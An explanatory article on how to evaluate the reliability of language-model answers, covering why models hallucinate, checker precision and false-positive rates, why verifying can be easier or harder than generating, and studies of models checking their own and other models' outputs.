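# Evaluating the reliability of generated answers and predictions

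## What it means to rely on a generated output

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write answers, summaries, forecasts and advice. Some of this output is wrong, and the errors usually read like the correct parts. Evaluating its reliability means finding out how far a user can act on it, given how often it is wrong and whether anything distinguishes the errors. The work borrows from statistics and software testing, and from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers had to decide how far to trust machines long before language models existed.

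### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it then picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

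p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given", so p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first.

These probabilities come from pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that no sentence in that text is labeled true or false, so the model gets only examples of fluent language. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions and makes fewer false claims, but it still writes one token at a time.

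Grammar and spelling follow patterns that recur in millions of sentences, so a large model gets them right almost always. A date of birth follows no such pattern, so a model has little to learn from if the training text mentions it once or never. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derived a lower bound on the errors of models that have only been pretrained. In their simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when the text itself has no errors. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear often in the training text.

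In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of that work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although the correct date is in autumn.

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) distinguishes two jobs that the same model does, predicting text and generating it. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 days the same probability. As a prediction, this is faultless. But a user who asks for the birthday gets a single date drawn from that distribution, which is wrong 364 times in 365 and is stated as fluently as if the model had known. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all, rather than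 from generating one word at a time, since people also speak one word at a time.

Fluency is poor evidence that a generated answer is true. With a human writer it is at least some evidence, because a person who gives a day and a month has usually looked them up. A model can produce the same detail without looking it up. Access to documents helps, but an assistant that takes a figure from the wrong year's column will report it just as fluently. Users also can't rely on asking the model how sure it is. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) describes an on-device model whose stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100 and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

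### Answers, predictions and judgements

An assistant might answer questions about the annual filings that listed companies must publish. If a user asks for last year's revenue, anyone can check the answer against the filing. If the user asks whether revenue will grow next year, nobody can check the answer until the next filing comes out. If the user asks whether management describes the company's risks candidly, two experienced analysts may never agree, even after reading the same filing.

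For the revenue figure, most of the effort goes into specifying whether the correct answer is the original or a later restated figure, and finding the source. Predictions are harder to mark because a single outcome proves little. A dry day does not refute a forecast that gave rain a 70% chance. An evaluator has to check many forecasts to see whether it rained on about 70% of the days given that chance. Kalai and colleagues also use a weather forecaster to explain calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and results.

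No later outcome can show whether a judgement was right. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of tone in an email, which may be acceptable to one user and wrong for another. An evaluator can measure how far people agree about the tone, but has to say which people, because those who rate the outputs may differ from those who will use them. A single paragraph from the filings assistant can contain a revenue figure, a forecast and a remark that the outlook is "solid", and an evaluator has to separate these before marking them.

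### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy, the share of outputs that are right, leaves out much of what a user wants to know. Two assistants might each answer 800 of 1,000 filing questions correctly, but one makes all its mistakes on questions about pension obligations, while the other's mistakes are scattered across topics. A user of the first can send pension questions to an analyst and accept the other answers, whereas a user of the second has reason to doubt all 1,000. Although the two are equally accurate, only the first is reliable in the sense that matters here, which is that the user can know when it fails, how badly and how predictably.

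*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of measurements on this contrast. It scores agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and databases, on consistency (the same behaviour over repeated runs), robustness (steady performance when wording or conditions change), predictability (confidence that matches results) and safety (limited harm when something goes wrong). Across 14 models released over 18 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only modestly. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* later added GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which newer models have since replaced, and found the same pattern. The overall reliability score is a plain average of the first three qualities, so its exact value means little. The lag behind accuracy is harder to dismiss, because it remained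 after the new models were added and after a correction to the consistency formula.

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' test of factual recall from autumn 2026, reports a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of the questions wrong and declines or half-answers the other 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and gives a wrong answer to 11% of the questions that it fails to get right, which implies that it gets roughly 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. When it fully answers a question, Fable 5.1 is therefore right about three times in four, and Gemini 4 Carbon about 93 times in 100. Someone who wants as many questions answered as possible would choose Fable 5.1, while someone who will act on the answers without checking them would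 choose Gemini 4 Carbon.

A ranking by accuracy alone hides whether a model declines to answer or answers wrongly. In figures OpenAI published for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model o4-mini ranks above the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, with 24% of questions right against 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined the rest.

Some researchers count accuracy as part of reliability. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as performing the intended functions accurately, consistently and robustly. This is closer to everyday speech, since few people would call an assistant reliable if it were predictably wrong half the time. But it combines accuracy with consistency, and a user needs to know about each separately.

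Zhao starts from the standard engineering definition of reliability, the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Both the requirements and the conditions depend on the user. In one evaluation that Zhao cites, the older OpenAI model GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who drew 90% of their questions from the first set would get about 87% right answers, while a user who drew 90% from the second would get about 59%. A list of known faults would not be enough to judge reliability, because it also matters how often a user runs into them. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults belonged to a class that caused trouble, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use.

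### The four outcomes of a check

Suppose the filings assistant answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. The assistant is the generator, the system that produces the output. Its base accuracy, the share of right answers before any checking, is 80%. A checker then accepts or rejects each answer. The checker may be a second model, a person with the filing, or a program that compares figures with a database. In this example, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

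| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The 90% is the checker's true-positive rate, the share of right outputs that it accepts (720 of 800). The 30% is its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts (60 of 200). "Positive" here means "accepted". A user who sees only the accepted outputs cares about precision, the share of those outputs that are right (720 of 780, or 92.3%). The check cuts the share of wrong outputs the user sees from 20% to 7.7%, but more than a third of the outputs it rejects are right (80 of 220).

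Precision depends on the generator as well as the checker. With b for base accuracy, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate:

precision = (b × TPR) ÷ (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

The same checker's precision drops to 75% when the generator is right only half the time, and rises to 98.3% when the generator is right 95% of the time. A supplier who advertises that "98% of approved answers are correct" may therefore have a good checker, or a mediocre one and easy questions.

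The two rates also affect precision unequally. If the checker for the filings assistant stopped rejecting right answers, precision would rise only from 92.3% to 93.0%. If it instead accepted half as many wrong answers, 30 rather than 60, precision would reach 96%. For a user who worries about wrong answers being accepted, the false-positive rate is the number to ask for, and suppliers of checking tools should have to state it.

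All of this assumes that somebody knows which 800 answers are right. Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one has occurred, because the procedure for detecting failures can miss some and report others that didn't happen. Nobody can fill in the table for predictions until the outcomes are known, and two people may fill it in differently for judgements.

### What each mistake costs

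The checker made two kinds of mistake, accepting 60 wrong answers and rejecting 80 right ones, and they do different damage. A rejected right answer has to be found again. If that takes an analyst ten minutes each time, replacing all 80 takes about 13 hours. The harm from an accepted wrong answer depends on how it is used. If the analyst is only choosing which companies to read about, a wrong figure might waste five minutes, and all 60 together waste five hours. In that use, the checker wastes more time by rejecting right answers than by accepting wrong ones. If the figures go into a report for investors and each error takes an eight-hour working day to correct, the same 60 answers waste 480 hours.

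The checker and its rates are the same in both cases, which is why no single figure for precision can be "good enough" in general. Kalai and colleagues make the same point by comparing an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with an invented capacity limit for an elevator, which could do a great deal. They also cite OpenAI's ranking, in which a correct answer is better than no answer and no answer is better than a wrong one. The decision to accept or reject an output depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify.

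Wrong answers also differ in severity. Of the 60, most might be off by a rounding error and a few by a factor of a thousand. An average over all 60 would hide the few large errors, so an evaluation should record severity separately.

How reliable an output needs to be also depends on whether someone checks it before it takes effect. Princeton University suggests that moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reviews, but that a system that serves customers or manages a database on its own is not reliable enough if it succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably the other 10%. Review makes up for moderate reliability only to the extent that the reviewer catches the errors.

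### What an evaluator has to find out

Anyone evaluating an assistant like this one has several questions to answer. Are its answers easier to check than to produce, and is a model that answers well also good at checking answers? What counts as a right answer, and how often does the assistant fail to give one? Which of the field's rules, tools or sources can expose a wrong answer? How many errors will a human reviewer catch, and is catching them worth the reviewer's time? When the assistant states a confidence, how well does that number predict whether the answer is right? Which answers should the user accept, which need further checking, and when should the assistant decline to answer? What kinds of error remain, and what causes them? Will the assistant give the same answer if it is asked the same question again?

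## Why checking an answer can be easier, or harder, than producing it

Suppose someone wants the prime factors of 8,633. The simplest method is trial division, which means dividing the number by each prime in turn, starting with 2, until one goes in exactly. The first 23 primes all leave a remainder, and the 24th, 89, goes in 97 times. Anyone given the answer "89 × 97" can confirm it with one multiplication, without knowing how the generator found it.

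The difference in work between multiplying two primes and factoring their product grows quickly with the size of the primes. Multiplying two 50-digit primes by the school method takes about 2,500 small multiplications, while recovering them from their product by trial division would mean trying more than 10⁴⁶ primes. Better methods can factor a number of that size, but the work they need still grows far faster than it does for multiplication.

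### Finding and checking in P versus NP

Computer scientists call a problem easy if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that are easy in this sense. NP is the class in which every "yes" comes with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" belongs to NP, and the evidence is 89. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the evidence and solve the problem itself. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that every problem in which a "yes" is easy to check is also easy to solve.

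Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) illustrates how checking an answer can be easier than producing it with a search of Facebook for 300 users who are all friends with each other. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try. But if someone supplies 300 names, a program can check them by looking up only 44,850 pairs.

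Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, according to Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026), but the question was still open in early December 2026. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP. That result, explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain formulas and does not settle P versus NP.

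Knowing whether P equals NP would help users less than they might expect, because the two classes describe how the work grows in the worst case, and a particular question may be much easier. A proof that P equals NP might yield only methods too slow to use. If the classes differ, factoring could still be easy, since nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP.

A claim that no solution exists can be harder to check. If Facebook contains no group of 300 mutual friends, there is no list of names to check, and the obvious way to confirm the claim is to rule out every possible group. The definition of NP guarantees short evidence only for "yes" answers. Whether every "no" also has a short proof is a separate open question, and most researchers expect that some do not. Some "no" answers are known to have short proofs. Confirming by trial division that 8,629 is prime means testing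 24 primes, as many as factoring 8,633 did, but mathematicians have found short certificates of primality that a program can check far faster for large numbers. Nobody has found a comparable way to prove that a large group of mutual friends doesn't exist.

A reader can check the filings assistant's answer "The company disclosed a lawsuit on page 61" in a minute, but checking "The company disclosed no lawsuits" takes as long as reading the filing.

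### Recall, computation and taste

Computation is only one reason a model might judge an answer better than it produces one. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between generation and verification.

Checking a factual answer can be easier than producing one, just as someone who can't recall a name may still recognize it in a list. To answer "What is the capital of France?", a language model has to generate a sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary, and an error at any step can spoil the answer, whereas "Is Paris the capital of France?" needs only a yes or a no. Davidson and colleagues also point to a result from statistical learning theory that learning the boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full distribution of the examples.

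Comparing the two abilities takes some care, because a coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no open ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract whatever a checker could score by always giving the more common verdict. With α for the share of candidate answers that are wrong, and TPR and FPR for the checker's true-positive and false-positive rates:

useful checking = (1 − α) × TPR + α × (1 − FPR) − max(α, 1 − α)

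Out of 1,000 answers, the filings assistant's checker accepts 720 right ones and rejects 140 wrong ones, so it is correct 86% of the time. Accepting every answer would be correct 80% of the time, so the checker adds only six percentage points. These percentages treat rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one as equally bad, though the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful.

A checker's score also depends on which wrong answers it is tested on. Rejecting "The capital of France is Banana" shows much less ability than rejecting "The capital of France is London", so an evaluator who tests a checker on obvious errors will overrate it.

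Davidson and colleagues trace the computational gap between finding a solution and checking one to P versus NP, and write that for many problems finding is "provably harder". That is too strong for problems in NP, because nobody has proved it. They also describe an aesthetic gap, in which people can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but can't write it, or even explain what makes it brilliant. Some models likewise rate a stronger model's writing above their own but can't match it. An evaluator can check facts and computations against a correct answer, but has no such standard for prose.

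In one paragraph, the filings assistant may recall the year a company was founded, find a set of subsidiaries whose revenues add up to a stated total, and summarise the result in readable English. A checker that does well on one of these tasks may do poorly on another.

### From classifying to generating

A model can't recall a birthday that never appeared in its training text, and it can't recognise the correct one either. Kalai and colleagues formalised this link in a theorem that bounds a model's error rate in generation by its error rate in classification.

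A finite set of plausible texts consists of the valid ones, V, and the errors, E, which number |V| and |E|. We assume that the training text contains no errors. The model gives each text x a probability p(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in E.

In what Kalai and colleagues call the "is-it-valid" problem, a classifier must mark each text it is given as valid or as an error. Half of the texts come from the same distribution as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The classifier's error rate, err_iiv, is the share of texts it marks wrongly.

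The model's own probabilities serve as the classifier. It marks a text as valid if p(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and as an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability that each error would have if the model generated nothing but errors, all equally often. The theorem then states:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ measures calibration at the threshold as the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

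The factor of two comes from the make-up of the exam. Each error that the classifier wrongly passes makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Now suppose that the valid texts the classifier wrongly fails make up 30% of the training text, and therefore 15% of the exam. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts can account for very little of this, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors, which is close to twice the 15% of the exam that the classifier wrongly failed.

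The bound is very close to the actual error rate for the model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays. One date is valid and 364 are errors. Each has a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier marks every date as an error. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half the exam, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both of which round to 99.73%.

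### Facts that appear once

Applying this to a whole body of training text requires an estimate of how many facts the text leaves out. Alan Turing devised a method for this kind of estimate. If a fifth of a naturalist's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about a fifth. In the same way, the share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how much is missing from it.

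The proof, which Kalai and colleagues give in a supplement, rests on a simple observation. The model's output can't depend on an answer that was absent from its training. One can therefore imagine that someone draws the true answer at random after training has finished. Against an answer drawn that way the classifier does no better than a coin flip on average, and the factor of two turns its error rate of one half into an error rate of about one for the generator. Let s be the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question anywhere in the training text, N the number of training examples, and |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a probability of at least 99%:

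err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, with s at 20% and δ at zero, a billion training examples give a lower bound of 18.9% on the error rate. A million examples give only 7.7%, because the third term is still large. The bound comes close to s only for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound, so the bound can't be improved much. This model memorises every answer it has seen and guesses at random among the rest.

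Classification can fail for reasons other than missing facts. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only the words "out of". It therefore cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow, and Kalai and colleagues show that it must get at least half of these completions wrong. More examples would not help. Classification can also fail because an answer is too hard to compute, such as what an encrypted message says. Both P versus NP and the statistical theorem apply to such questions.

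### What the theorem covers

The inequality holds for any model, but it forces errors only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to all the texts above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training tends to make that correction. In the 2025 version, Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. They reproduce OpenAI's figures showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred outputs.

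A system can avoid errors if it does not have to match the training text. For example, it could always output "I don't know", or it could answer only the questions that a database and a calculator can handle and decline the rest. In both cases, δ is large. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the error that remains after later training to scoring that rewards guessing.

In this statistical sense, generating valid text is at least as hard as classifying text as valid or invalid. A model that can't tell valid text from errors will generate errors, and even one that tells them apart well may still generate some. The theorem doesn't cover how long either task takes.

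It also does not justify letting a model mark its own answers. The errors in the exam are random, whereas a checker in use has to deal with the errors that the generator actually makes. The model tends to give those errors a high probability, and the classifier in the theorem accepts exactly the texts that have a high probability. If a model gives a high probability to one wrong birthday, this classifier will accept that date and reject the other 363 wrong dates. It will score very well on the wrong dates in the exam but be useless to the person who asked.

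### Claims about everything

The argument from P versus NP to everyday work has a more basic weakness, which is that computer scientists define NP to contain only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than producing. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, such as one line that prints "hello", but Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because a general checker has to handle every program, while a programmer can choose an easy one to write.

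Many useful claims are hard to check because they cover every case. "This program has no bugs" is a claim about every input the program might receive, and "This review omits nothing important" is a claim about every paper the reviewer might have included. One bug or one important missing paper refutes the claim, but no single observation confirms it. Checking is even harder if the author wants to deceive, because the author can hide a flaw in one place and the checker has to search everywhere it might be.

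Sceptics think everyday experience makes checking seem easier than it is. Managers delegate the kinds of work they can inspect, so they mostly see cases where inspection is easy. Reviewing a scientific paper takes less time than writing one, but only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every mistake. Auditors sometimes expose a fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it, but nobody knows how many frauds they miss.

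People who think that checking is usually easier also have good examples. A customer can tell whether software does its job by using it, especially if the programmer supplies tests and a clear explanation. Checking that general relativity or quantum mechanics fits the observations is far easier than inventing either theory. A buyer can test a quantum computer by running calculations on it, without knowing how to build one. Examining how data from the Large Hadron Collider support a claim takes physicists much less work than designing and building the collider did.

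They also have an answer to the halting example. A customer who can't tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for one that obviously does, such as a program that repeats a step exactly 100 times. The customer only needs to be able to recognise some good programs, not judge every program. Although it is hard to confirm that a program is secure, it is usually easy to confirm that a particular hole in it is real, because whoever found the hole can use it to break in. One person or model can therefore search for faults while another checks only the ones found.

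Pointing out flaws in an answer works less well where nothing can settle the dispute. In a trial, a lawyer may correctly point out the flaw in an opponent's argument and still fail to convince the jury. Sceptics add that the lack of known examples of hard-to-verify faults proves little, because people tend not to notice such faults. In software, at least, some of them are discovered later, when a program crashes or someone attacks it.

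The optimists have the better of it for work that a user can try out, and for work that the user can reject whenever it is unclear. Their examples do not make claims about everything easy to confirm. A failed search for faults is only partial evidence, and its strength depends on how good the search was. Suppose that 20% of literature reviews omit an important paper, and that a second searcher finds the omission 70% of the time if there is one. If the searcher finds nothing, the chance of an omission falls from 20% to 7%:

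(0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80) = 0.07

Another search by someone equally good would reduce it to about 2%, but only if the two searchers tend to miss different papers. Two people who use the same database and the same keywords will miss many of the same ones. For some claims about software, a stronger option is a formal proof that a program can check line by line.

### What makes a task easy to check

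In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts tasks by how much effort it takes to check an answer compared with producing it. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet proposed in one sentence might take years to test.

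If a question has a single right answer, as an addition problem does, checking an answer never has to take much more work than producing one, because the checker can work out the answer again and compare. An essay question has no single right answer, so writing a second essay would not show whether the first is true.

Wei lists five conditions that make a task easy to verify: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are, not just marked pass or fail. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side one, a geometry puzzle that Google's AlphaEvolve system worked on, meets all five conditions.

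Wei chose these conditions for training models, since a developer can train a model by trial and error wherever a program can score the attempts. Someone who only has to accept or reject an answer doesn't need to rank answers, and someone with a single answer doesn't need to check thousands at once. But nearly everyone benefits from agreement on what makes an answer good, fast checks, and results that closely track the answer's quality. Four everyday tasks meet the conditions to very different degrees.

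| Task | Agreement | Speed | Many at once | Link to quality | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a train that arrives before 9:00 and costs under £40 | Yes | Seconds, on the operator's site | Yes | Close, until fares change | By price or arrival time |
| Add up 60 receipts | Yes | As slow as adding them again by hand | Yes, with a program | Close, unless both totals rest on the same misread receipt | By size of the error |
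| Summarise a 40-page lease and omit nothing that could cost the tenant money | Mostly | Hours, to read the lease | Only with many readers | Loose, because readers miss clauses | Roughly, by what is missing |
| Design a diet that lowers blood pressure | Yes | Months | Only in a large trial | Loose for one person, whose other habits also change | By the fall in blood pressure |

Even if everyone agrees that the diet should lower blood pressure, checking whether it does takes months. The lease summary is harder to check than it looks because the request contains the word "nothing", which makes the summary a claim about all 40 pages. If the assistant gives a page number for each clause it mentions, the tenant can check those clauses in minutes, but the page numbers do not help the tenant find a clause that the summary leaves out.

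Wei suggests doing some of the work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a hard competition problem in seconds, and a good set of tests makes code similarly quick to check. A lawyer could spend three hours listing every clause in the lease that might cost the tenant money. If marking a summary against that list took five minutes, 100 summaries would take a little over 11 hours, including the time to make the list. They would take 300 hours if each marker had to read the lease afresh. The list is useful to a developer who wants to compare many assistants on one document, but a tenant with a different lease has no list and must either read all 40 pages or rely on a checker that works without one.

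## Whether models that answer well also check well

Early chatbots were often worse at choosing good responses than their writing would suggest. People who can write a good summary of an article can usually also pick a good one from a list. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu et al., 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks, including dialogue, summarising and reading comprehension. In one version of each task, the models and people wrote a response, and in the other they chose between ready-made responses. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one of the models did better than people at writing but worse at choosing.

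GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the other options were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People did about equally well in both cases. GPT-4 also made mistakes about its own writing. It wrote a story whose characters spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design.

These results show that the models judged worse than people who write equally well. The models' judging can't be compared directly with their own writing, because human raters could accept many different written responses, while each choice had a single right option. For someone who wants to use a model as a checker, it matters more whether the answers it accepts are more accurate than the full set it was given to check.

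### What a checker adds

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer the same question many times and judge each answer, then compared the accuracy of the accepted answers with the accuracy of all of them. In their illustration, a model calculates a babysitter's pay five times and gets it right three times. It accepts three of the five answers, two of which are right, so accuracy rises from 60% for all the answers to 66.7% for the accepted ones.

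Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this difference the verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − base accuracy

For the filings assistant, it is 92.3% − 80%, or 12.3 percentage points. Substituting the earlier formula for precision, with A for the share of all answers that the checker accepts, shows what the gain depends on:

verifier gain = b × (1 − b) × (TPR − FPR) ÷ A

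A checker that accepts wrong answers as often as right ones doesn't improve accuracy, and one that accepts wrong answers more often lowers it. The gain from checking shrinks as base accuracy (b) approaches 100%, because there are fewer errors to remove.

Lu and colleagues intended the verifier gain for systems in which the generator keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. They tested this procedure on 144 pairs of models. The gain predicted the improvement from retrying well, and better with ten attempts than with three. But retrying can help much less than the gain suggests if the generator keeps making the same mistakes. Suppose the filings assistant gives the same wrong answers to the same 200 questions every time, while the checker's verdicts vary. The checker will eventually accept all 200, and accuracy will stay at 80%. If the user instead discards every answer the checker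 rejects the first time, 92.3% of the remaining answers are correct.

Song and colleagues tested base models on mathematics questions, with 128 answers to each question. The smallest models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Among larger models, the gain in percentage points showed no steady trend. The researchers also measured relative gain, which is the gain as a share of the possible improvement, so a model that goes from 90% to 95% has a relative gain of half. Relative gain grew steadily with pretraining computation for some ways of asking for a verdict, such as a score from 1 to 10 with reasons.

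Models of different sizes also checked each other's answers. The largest model in the Qwen-2 family has 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the smallest has half a billion. On school mathematics, checking by the largest model raised the accuracy of the smallest model's answers by 24.9 points, but raised the accuracy of its own answers by only 2.4 points. When the smallest model checked the largest model's answers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

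### Hard problems and strong generators

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) separated the effects of the problem, the generator and the checker. The experiment used 14 open-weight models and GPT-4o, with 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Every model answered every problem 64 times. All 15 then checked samples of one another's answers, with four right and four wrong answers from each generator to each problem where possible. The study measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it.

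The share of wrong answers that checkers rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty, but they accepted more of the right answers on easier problems. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so they reject a right answer when their own solution is wrong. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind.

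The strength of the generator mainly affected how often checkers caught wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Differences in the problems don't explain the drop, because Zhou and colleagues included only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while a strong model is more likely to miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from the same developer, which may have made the drop steeper, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern.

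Suppose the filings assistant gets a better model and now answers 950 of the 1,000 questions correctly. The checker still accepts 90% of the right answers, but the remaining errors are more convincing, so it accepts 60% of them.

| | Original assistant | Stronger assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before checking | 800 | 950 |
| Right answers accepted | 720 | 855 |
| Right answers rejected | 80 | 95 |
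| Wrong answers accepted | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 140 | 20 |
| Precision | 92.3% | 96.6% |
| Verifier gain | 12.3 points | 1.6 points |

The gain fell mostly because there were fewer errors to remove. If the checker had still accepted only 30% of the wrong answers, the gain would have been 3.3 points. The remaining errors were also harder to catch, which halved the gain again.

The user is better off with the stronger assistant, but the checker now creates too much work for the errors it removes. It used to reject 80 right answers while removing 140 wrong ones, and it now rejects 95 while removing 20. If an analyst needs ten minutes to replace each rejected right answer, removing one error now takes about 48 minutes of work, up from six.

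Zhou and colleagues also compared how well each model solved problems with how well it checked them. They measured checking by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50%. Across all problems, better solvers were better checkers. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty but almost disappeared on hard ones. Balanced accuracy in mathematics levelled off at about 65% however good the solver, and on hard reasoning problems it was below 50%. On easy problems, it rose sharply once a model could solve about 90% of them.

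All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current generators are much stronger, so if the pattern has continued, their errors will be even harder for a checker of the same quality to catch.

### Checking one's own answers

The easiest checker to use is the model that wrote the answer. Lu and colleagues compared self-checking with checking by another model from the same family and by a model from a different family. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and school mathematics to questions about natural and social science. Checkers from a different family produced the largest gains, and self-checking produced the smallest.

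Models that were better at solving problems gave more correct verdicts overall, but they also accepted more of the wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. Lu and colleagues traced this to similarity between the models' solutions. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists for every pair of models. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's errors.

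A model may also miss its own errors because they are hard for any checker to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) accounted for this in a study of questions about medical images by adjusting statistically for how lenient each checker was and how convincing each generator's errors were. For all six checkers, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were still between 2.32 and 8.53 times higher if the checker had produced it.

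The filings assistant's checker accepts 30% of wrong answers, or odds of 3 to 7. If the assistant checked itself and these odds rose by the same factors, it would accept between 50% and 79% of its own errors. Precision would fall from 92.3% to between 87.8% and 82.0%. At 82.0%, the verifier gain would be only two points.

Lu and colleagues found almost no gain from self-checking in newer reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues, whose models got better at checking themselves with more pretraining. Lu and colleagues point out that the earlier study covered older models, and they also found larger gains in older families. They argue that reasoning models already check their work while answering, so a separate check afterwards mostly repeats it. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of outputs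 from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

The explanation is plausible, but a search for phrases is weak evidence for it, because a model can write "wait" and carry on as before. The two studies also conflict less than they seem to. Song and colleagues found their trend in the relative gain and, like Lu and colleagues, found no such trend in the gain in points.

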